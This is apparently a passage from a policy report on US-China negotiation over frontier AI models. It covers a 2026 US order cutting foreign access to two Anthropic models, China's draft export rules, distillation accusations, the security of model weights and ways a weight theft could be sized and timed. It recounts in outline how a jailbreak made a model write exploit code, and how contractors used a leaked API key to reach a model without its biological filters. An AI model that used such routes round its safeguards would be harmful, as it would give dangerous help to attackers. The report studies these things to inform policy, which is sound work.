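On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

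The legal basis is only partly known. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities and gave no details of the concern. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that a particular item now needs a licence, without first writing a general rule, but it is not established that the department used this power in June. It is also unclear what was exported, since a person with hosted access receives a model's answers but not the model itself. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the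 order the first export control to target specific AI models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American case.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and for one of these it wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners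 an ability that a Chinese model already offered. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards as they were before the order and as revised after it, and judged both versions extremely strong.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so Anthropic believed that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

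The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) puts the number at more than a hundred companies, along with some government agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, for customers the government knew, while the safer version remained unavailable to everyone. Officials evidently trusted the identity of the users more than the safeguards.

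On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks, and computing power for research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His wording fits a licensing system, although Anthropic was still, in effect, asking Congress to create one.

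The episode showed that Washington can cut off foreign users within hours, which is useful to a negotiator, but it produced very little that a negotiator could reuse. Lutnick's letter applied the term "Covered Models" only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and there are no published criteria for the category. Nationality is also a crude test of danger, because it restricts a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer alike but not an American who works for either.

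### Who may use Mythos

Reports on who can use Mythos differ mainly because access kept changing. Before the order, Anthropic was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. After the June easing, only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5, and Reuters still described access that way in July.

In August Anthropic introduced a more limited form of access. Business customers of its Claude Security product could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not send the model their own requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk arises when a user can steer the model directly, and that a user who receives only a patch has little chance to do so.

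By late November the newest version was open to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams apply through a verification programme, which now has three levels of access. Applicants must describe their organisation, the person applying and their security work, and sign a statement about their own security controls, but American nationality is not a condition. Individuals may apply only for the level called Defense access.

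Chinese organisations remain excluded under Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules, which do not depend on the June order and which the companies can change without anyone's approval. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve, including China, wherever that company operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

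These exclusions weaken the case for treating the order as a bargaining chip. Chinese companies had no approved access to Fable 5, so Washington had none to take away or give back. The users who lost access were Americans and citizens of other countries that Anthropic serves.

### China's talks with its own companies

China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai over about a month in June and July to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The National Development and Reform Commission also attended. Three unnamed people told Reuters about the meetings, and The Straits Times published its report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

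Participants discussed limits on closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, and harsher penalties for leaks and theft. Two of the sources said that any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Two sources also told Reuters that Beijing was deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. So the American model was a cause of the Chinese talks, though nothing in the report suggests that Beijing meant to trade its restrictions for anything.

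Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but pointed to a scheme that Chinese legal experts had discussed in May, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. It has three tiers:

1. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice.
2. More advanced technologies would go through a security review.
3. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models could not release them publicly, or could offer them only inside China.

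This was a round-table proposal, not government policy. Still, the third tier is the closest either country has come to a standing rule on foreign access, and it would be more drastic than anything Washington has kept in place.

### The October draft

Beijing's next step was much milder. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters.

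In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign place. Under the draft, a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad for local use is exporting technology and needs a licence, which is automatic in lower-risk cases such as installation on the company's own cloud. Serving foreigners through an API, a website or an app does not count as exporting the model, and neither does putting a lightweight version on a user's device. Open-source releases would receive automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would fall outside the rules.

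The June order stopped foreigners from using a model they had never received, while the October draft regulates the transfer of a model but not its use. American and Chinese officials comparing their "export controls on frontier models" would therefore be using the same term for different acts.

The lists overlap on one subject, AI cyber capabilities. The Chinese draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. The spokesperson warned that such tools could endanger the security of China and of humanity if non-state actors obtained them, and said China was willing to work with other countries against the spread of AI technology and loss of control over it. Bessent had proposed something similar in May, but both governments left it out of their September texts. As the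 spokesperson described it, the ministry's exemption for hosted use applies to restricted models. The spokesperson did not extend it to the prohibited technologies, so it is uncertain how the ministry would treat a hosted service that writes malicious code.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited list also covers the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. These systems are closer to state secrets than to products, and foreigners would hardly have expected to use them.

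Only an interim measure took effect with the announcement. It required exporters to register certain transfers with the authorities from 16 October. Final rules were to follow a consultation that ran until 15 November. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of China's best-known developers, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models were already available to users outside China. The ministry says that the revision is routine and targets no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

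The retreat from the July ideas makes commercial sense. Chinese companies have won foreign customers with cheap models, and a ban on foreign use would send those customers back to American competitors. The retreat also leaves Beijing with no access ban to trade in arms-control talks.

### Restrictions on using the rival's models

Each country has also begun to limit its own people's use of the other's models. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, starting 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Programming assistants send users' code to the company that runs them, so any large technology firm has reason to be careful with a rival's product.

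In the United States, the worry is that companies will come to depend on Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American businesses are less keen on restrictions, and in July dozens of start-ups asked the Trump administration to be cautious about any ban and to consider one only for government use.

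The two governments are unlikely to bargain over these limits, because neither will promise to let its power companies or weapons makers rely on the other's software. But the limits reduce how much either country could gain from an agreement on access, because each loses less from a cut-off as it relies less on the other's models.

### Distillation and the accusation of September 2026

The American case against Chinese access rests heavily on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model (the "student") to imitate the answers of a stronger model (the "teacher"). The usual method adjusts the student's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the text the teacher wrote. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, but it needs a great many of the teacher's answers, because the student mostly learns what those answers show.

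Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of this earlier in the year, and that the White House joined them in an April memo. Kratsios argued then that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

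On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed accusation so far, against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026), the agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had used millions of exchanges with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to copy their abilities. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop reports that one method was to spread requests across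 many accounts and platforms.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless and had no legal basis, but it mostly defended distillation itself. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said in the same statement that it was ready for professional discussions on AI.

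The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to its scale, concealment and targets, while the Chinese reply answers a charge against the technique itself. A narrower rule, such as a ban on using false identities to buy model access in bulk, would not require Beijing to accept that its companies are thieves. Its companies would still lose a cheap source of training data, so they would want something in return.

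Distillation also explains why Washington is unlikely to open American models to Chinese customers as part of a deal. Even the lowest levels of access can pass on some of a model's abilities, and American officials believe this is already narrowing their lead.

### What a reciprocal deal on access could contain

Neither government will trade away its general policy on foreign users, so a deal would have to cover something narrower. Three possibilities are notice before a government cuts off foreign users, access for people who defend civilian systems, and agreed checks on customers who want models with relaxed safeguards. No official on either side is known to have proposed any of them in this form. The ratings below are judgements under the five tests.

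| Test | Notice before a cut-off | Access for defenders | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Little effect on relative position | Passes | Doubtful | Passes for closed models |
| Compliance that can be seen | Passes | Partly | Partly |
| Authority able to commit | Passes | Needs the companies too | Passes |
| Separability from chips | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |

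Advance notice of a cut-off would be the easiest promise to keep and to check, because customers find out at once when a service stops. But it would be of little use, because China has few approved users of the best American models to protect, and Americans who have downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. Notice would also be hardest to give when a government most wanted to act, since officials who fear that attackers are exploiting a model will not leave it running for another two weeks. The June order took effect immediately for that sort of reason. A promise to explain a cut-off within a day would be more realistic. If Washington suddenly barred all foreigners from a model known for its hacking ability, Chinese officials might wonder whether an attack was coming, and a short message about a faulty safeguard could calm them.

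The case for giving defenders access rests on a common interest. Chinese officials fear what Mythos could do to their systems, and Americans could suffer if criminals broke into a Chinese bank or port that US companies depend on. Anthropic's August arrangement offers a way to share the benefit without sharing the model, because a defender could receive patches without being able to request an attack. But the defender has to submit its code to an American company, and Beijing would surely forbid that for a power grid. A list of flaws in Chinese software would also be valuable to American intelligence. The idea works better for open-source software that both countries use, because one repair protects everyone. Anthropic has already set aside $35 million in credits for such work without asking China for anything in return.

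Customer checks are the best candidate for arms-control talks. Each government would require its companies to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do before giving it a model with relaxed safeguards for hacking or similarly dangerous work. Both governments would keep their countries' models and their own access to them. The checks would exclude criminals, terrorists and anonymous buyers, which makes this a case of joint withholding. The Chinese ministry's October warning about non-state actors is good evidence that Beijing sees the same danger. The American and Chinese commerce departments already handle the relevant controls, so the presidents would only need to instruct agencies that know the subject. The rule could also be simple enough to meet Schelling's standard for informal limits, since a company either has verified such a customer's identity or has not.

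Compliance would be harder to check because neither side would open its customer records to the other, but each could send in test buyers with false papers to see whether they got through. Determined buyers can get around weak checks by routing requests across many accounts, as the American agencies described in September.

Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American "know your customer" proposal was meant to extend the November chip rule, which checks who uses overseas data centres, or to catch people distilling American models. To be credible, the agreement would have to apply only to models with relaxed safeguards and exclude ordinary business use.

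The checks would stop protecting people if the most capable hacking models became available outside hosted access. AsiaOne reports that Mythos has prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. If one of these companies released such a model with open weights, or had the weights stolen, a buyer whom every company had turned away could run the model on rented chips.

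## Controls on who holds the weights

Rules on weight custody cover who has copies of a model's weights, where the copies are, how the holders protect them, and who is responsible for a loss. Customer checks cannot protect the weights themselves.

### Why custody differs from access

A company that serves a model to millions of people needs many copies of its weights, usually spread over several data centres, some owned by cloud providers. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this would probably become rarer.

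An incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows the difference between controlling access to a model and controlling its weights. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take the weights. If they had, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model by revoking API keys.

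*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. A year later the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders before the leak.

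Stolen weights also come without most of the developer's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a thief who took one would have both.

Guarding the weights does not protect everything a rival wants. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an engineer can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A rival can also distill a model without access to its weights.

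### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the added measures |
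|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very restricted access, software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
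| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks |

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

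On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Both companies lack sufficient protection against state-backed hackers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026).

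Anthropic objects that RAND made these assessments without seeing its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic describes state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and says that no frontier developer has adequate security against them. The unnamed sources may be slightly wrong, but neither company claims to be safe from China's best hackers. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Copying a company's weights is much harder than getting into its systems, but a state intelligence service is also far more capable than Hacktron.

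There is no comparable public assessment of the Chinese laboratories, so a negotiator would not know whose weights are easier to steal.

Level 5 is still some years away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, and staff would have to move large files between them on encrypted physical media. In May Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon, though it had postponed the physical security meant to accompany them.

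### How long a theft takes

The size of the weights is one of the developer's main defences against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the hardware lets only one gigabyte a day leave the building, sending it takes 1,000 days, by which time the model is nearly three years old.

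A thief could cut this time to 500 days by storing each parameter in half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a limit on the network is useless unless guards also control what people carry out. RAND's level 4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights.

The bigger difficulty is that paying customers also need data to leave the building. A gigabyte of text is about 250 million tokens, the word fragments that models produce, at roughly four bytes each. If an average user receives 5,000 tokens a day, one gigabyte serves 50,000 people. A service with 100 million such users sends out two terabytes a day, enough to hide two copies of the model. Spreading the work over 100 sites reduces this to 20 gigabytes a day per site, but a thief at one site could still steal the model in 50 days.

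A strict limit is therefore practical for a model that a company uses only internally, such as one that does its AI research, but much less practical for a popular product. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits were very useful, or were ineffective and would badly hurt legitimate use.

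### American law

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that mostly concerned chips but also covered model weights. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department would normally refuse a licence for China, while most companies based in the United States or 18 close partners did not need one.

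The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a foreign laboratory could download a better open model.

One weakness of the threshold was that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

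On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials promised a replacement, but no general rule on weights appears to have followed. The June 2026 order was a letter to one company about who could use two models, and accounts of the November 2026 rule describe controls on chips and on the customers of data centres. An American company moving a frontier model to a foreign data centre therefore has no published standard for weights to consult, though it might well ask the Commerce Department first.

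American law also has gaps in who is responsible when weights are lost, and it mostly treats the company as the victim. Federal prosecutors can charge someone who steals trade secrets for a foreign government with economic espionage, as they did with Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied files about the company's AI supercomputers. The company's own duties are lighter. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic's framework would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident.

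Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Arms control would need a change like this, because Washington cannot promise a foreign government that American laboratories will meet a standard that Washington does not impose.

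### Chinese law

Chinese officials have gone further towards treating a leak as harm to the state. In the meetings of June and July 2026, they discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to one of the sources in the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. No such change is known to have become law. It would put careless employees as well as spies at risk of prosecution, and it would have to distinguish a leak from a release that a company chose to make.

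China's October draft on technology exports also mainly controls who holds the weights. It would require a license to transfer restricted models to foreign servers, but would not restrict most use of hosted models.

Beijing has tightened its control over AI companies and their staff. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the authorities issued broad new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. They have also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad broke export control law. The Straits Times reports that China has extended travel restrictions to top AI staff at private companies.

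These measures have little to do with weights. Manus became known for an agent that ran on other companies' models, so Meta was mostly buying a product and the people who could improve it. A travel ban keeps an engineer's knowledge in the country, but a thief can send a terabyte of weights abroad without traveling. The two governments would find it hard to trade such limits, because the United States has no equivalent ban on its own AI researchers' travel and would struggle to justify one in court.

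### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have closed and open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights brings in no money directly, but Chinese companies have other reasons to do it. Foreign businesses that would never send their data to a server in China will run a Chinese model on their own machines. Outside programmers find faults and build tools for the model, which makes the next version more attractive. Alibaba also rents out cloud computing, so it can earn money from people who use its free models.

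The shortage of chips is another reason for Chinese companies to release their models' weights. American export controls have made chips hard for them to get, and a company that hosts its own model needs chips to serve every request. Users who run an open-weight model supply their own chips.

Chinese developers release their models' weights partly out of pride and partly to attract recruits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary lead and that the company's lasting advantage was its team. The strategy has worked well, and Chinese models have spread widely abroad since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

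These companies would lose much of this if future releases were limited. They could still sell hosted access, but they would need many more chips and would lose the customers who distrust Chinese servers. Some of those customers would move to American open-weight models, which the Trump administration encouraged in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The limits would not affect earlier releases. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

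These costs help to explain why the October draft was so much milder than the legal experts' proposal in May.

### Three possible agreements

The two governments could agree to delay the release of dangerous open weights, promise not to steal each other's weights, or require their own laboratories to meet the same minimum security standard. No official is known to have proposed any of these measures in this form. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would perform on the five tests.

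| Test | Delay on dangerous weights | Pledge not to steal | Common security minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| Little effect on relative position | Fails without compensation | Doubtful | Passes at level 3 |
| Compliance that can be seen | Mostly passes | Fails | Partly |
| Authority able to commit | Doubtful in the US | Passes | Needs new US rules |
| Separability from chips | Doubtful | Passes | Passes |

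### A delay on dangerous open weights

Both governments have reason to fear a freely available model that can break into well-defended systems. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in September as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen was complaining about American models, but if a Chinese company published the weights of a similar model, criminals could use it against hospitals and banks in China as easily as in the United States.

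A joint rule would have to apply before a model's weights are published. Export officials in both countries have already accepted this reasoning. The US rule of January 2025 did not cover published weights, and the Chinese draft does not cover technology already in the public domain.

The rule would also need a fixed line. It would be better to base that line on a test of what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software without human help. If the rule instead covered "the most capable models", the line would move every few months, and the rule would restrict many models that are only good at harmless tasks such as writing emails.

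A permanent ban on such models would hurt Chinese companies more than Beijing is likely to accept. A delay would hurt them less. The developer could offer the model only through hosted access for perhaps six months, while vetted defenders used it to find and repair software flaws, and then publish the weights. This makes sense for hacking, where repairs reduce the danger, but much less for biological weapons, because software repairs don't protect people from pathogens.

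A breach of a ban on publishing dangerous models' weights would be unusually easy to detect, because anyone can see when a company posts them online. The two sides could still disagree over whether a model was dangerous enough to be covered, and a company could leak its weights deliberately and claim it was an accident.

The rule might be harder to enforce in the United States than in China. Chinese officials could attach a waiting period to the licences in the October draft. US export law generally does not cover published software, and American courts in the 1990s and 2000 treated encryption source code as protected speech. If the Commerce Department tried to stop an American company from publishing weights, it might lose in court, perhaps even if Congress had given it clearer authority.

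The burden would fall mostly on China, and the chip dispute makes it heavier. Beijing could reasonably say that its companies would need more chips if they had to host their models for six months. Washington would be asking those companies to stop relying on their customers' chips while keeping them from getting enough of their own. Companies in other countries could also publish similar models, so the two governments would have to persuade at least a few of those countries to join.

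### A pledge not to steal weights

The United States and China have tried a pledge against theft before. On 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama and President Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft the year before and was threatening sanctions.

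Intrusions fell, but most of the decline came before the pledge. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and counted about 60 network break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. It found that the decline began in mid-2014 and attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. It also saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

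The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement, although he thought the number of attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies. The pledge probably helped keep theft down for a year or two, but the counts don't show how much of the drop was due to the pledge and how much to the earlier threats.

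Such a pledge would work less well for weights than for trade secrets. A company is much better off if it loses 90 percent fewer trade secrets, but a laboratory permanently loses exclusive control of its best model if the weights are stolen even once. Suppose that each serious attempt to steal a model has a 5 percent chance of working. With 60 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If a pledge cut the number of attempts by 90 percent, to six, the chance would still be about 26 percent.

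The 2015 pledge also left room for ordinary spying. It banned only theft for commercial gain, and both governments accepted that states steal military and political secrets. A frontier model can write a company's software and help an intelligence service break into a foreign network, so either government could call a theft of weights legitimate espionage. A useful pledge would have to cover theft of weights for any purpose, but neither government has ever promised not to steal the other's military technology.

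The incentive to steal model weights is also growing. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. An intelligence service might be able to reproduce such a discovery by stealing the model behind it.

Cheating would be hard to detect. RAND notes that most state hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the public never hears of the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks. In the repeated game, cheating would bring a large gain and a small chance of being caught, the conditions under which a promise is least likely to be kept.

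A promise to act against private thieves would be more realistic. Shortly before Xi's visit in 2015, Chinese police arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's request. Each government could promise to investigate anyone on its territory who sold or used the other country's stolen weights, and to order companies to delete them. Neither government would have to give up its own spying, so the promise would probably do little when the thief works for the state.

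### Shared security and the Soviet precedent

The United States once spent billions of dollars securing a rival's nuclear weapons and material. When the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, its successor states had thousands of nuclear warheads and hundreds of tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, often behind weak fences and with poor records. In November 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem.

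The work later expanded, and American and Russian laboratories installed fences, radiation detectors at gates, and computer systems to track material. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Most of the cooperation with Russia continued for more than two decades, through good and bad relations, until Moscow ended it at the end of 2014 during the dispute over Ukraine.

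Russia kept the Americans out of some of its most sensitive buildings, so they could not always see what they had paid for. US officials sometimes had to consider photographs, videotapes and written assurances from site managers instead of visits. This precedent is encouraging for AI, where neither government would give the other's engineers access to its best models.

Other features of the precedent do not apply here. Russia was short of money and needed the help, whereas China would see an American offer to secure its laboratories as an insult or an intelligence operation. Uranium is also easier to account for, because a theft reduces the amount in the store, while a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place.

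Each government wants the other's weights to be safe from criminals and terrorists, but would probably like its own spies to be able to steal them. Washington had no wish to steal Russian plutonium in the 1990s, but the National Security Agency may well be interested in an unreleased Chinese model, and Chinese intelligence is surely interested in Mythos.

Both governments could use RAND's scale to get around this. A laboratory at level 3 should be able to stop criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees, but not the best state hackers. If both governments required level 3 for closed models above an agreed threshold of danger, each would be protected from thieves who might attack either country, and neither would have to give up much espionage. The leading American laboratories are already close to level 3. Each government could have its own assessors examine its laboratories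 and tell the other only whether they had passed.

The security advice would not be secret, since anyone, including engineers at Alibaba, can read RAND's study and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, similarly made public US plans for electronic locks on nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt such locks too. Publishing general methods does not require the other side's consent, and it avoids the risk that a visiting adviser learns how to steal the laboratory's weights.

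A common minimum would still be hard to verify from outside, and a government could pass a favoured company that did not meet it. The minimum would also need regular revision. Nevo warns that AI models are making attackers with few resources more capable, so a criminal group may soon be able to do what only a state agency could do in 2024. The laboratories would then need some of the level 4 measures to keep out the same criminals, and each government would have to accept that its own spies would find the rival's models harder to reach.

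## Safety testing before release

Delaying the release of dangerous open weights, or setting minimum security standards for dangerous closed models, would require a way to tell which models are dangerous. Developers and governments do this with safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Pre-release testing is also one of the few concrete subjects Bessent has named for the new dialogue.

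### How an evaluation works

Testers start by choosing a threat, such as a small group with basic scientific training that wants to make a biological weapon. They break the attack into steps and design harmless tasks that resemble the hardest steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers measure uplift, which is how much the model raises the success rate. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can do very well on biology exams and still give little uplift, because novices could have found the same answers in a textbook.

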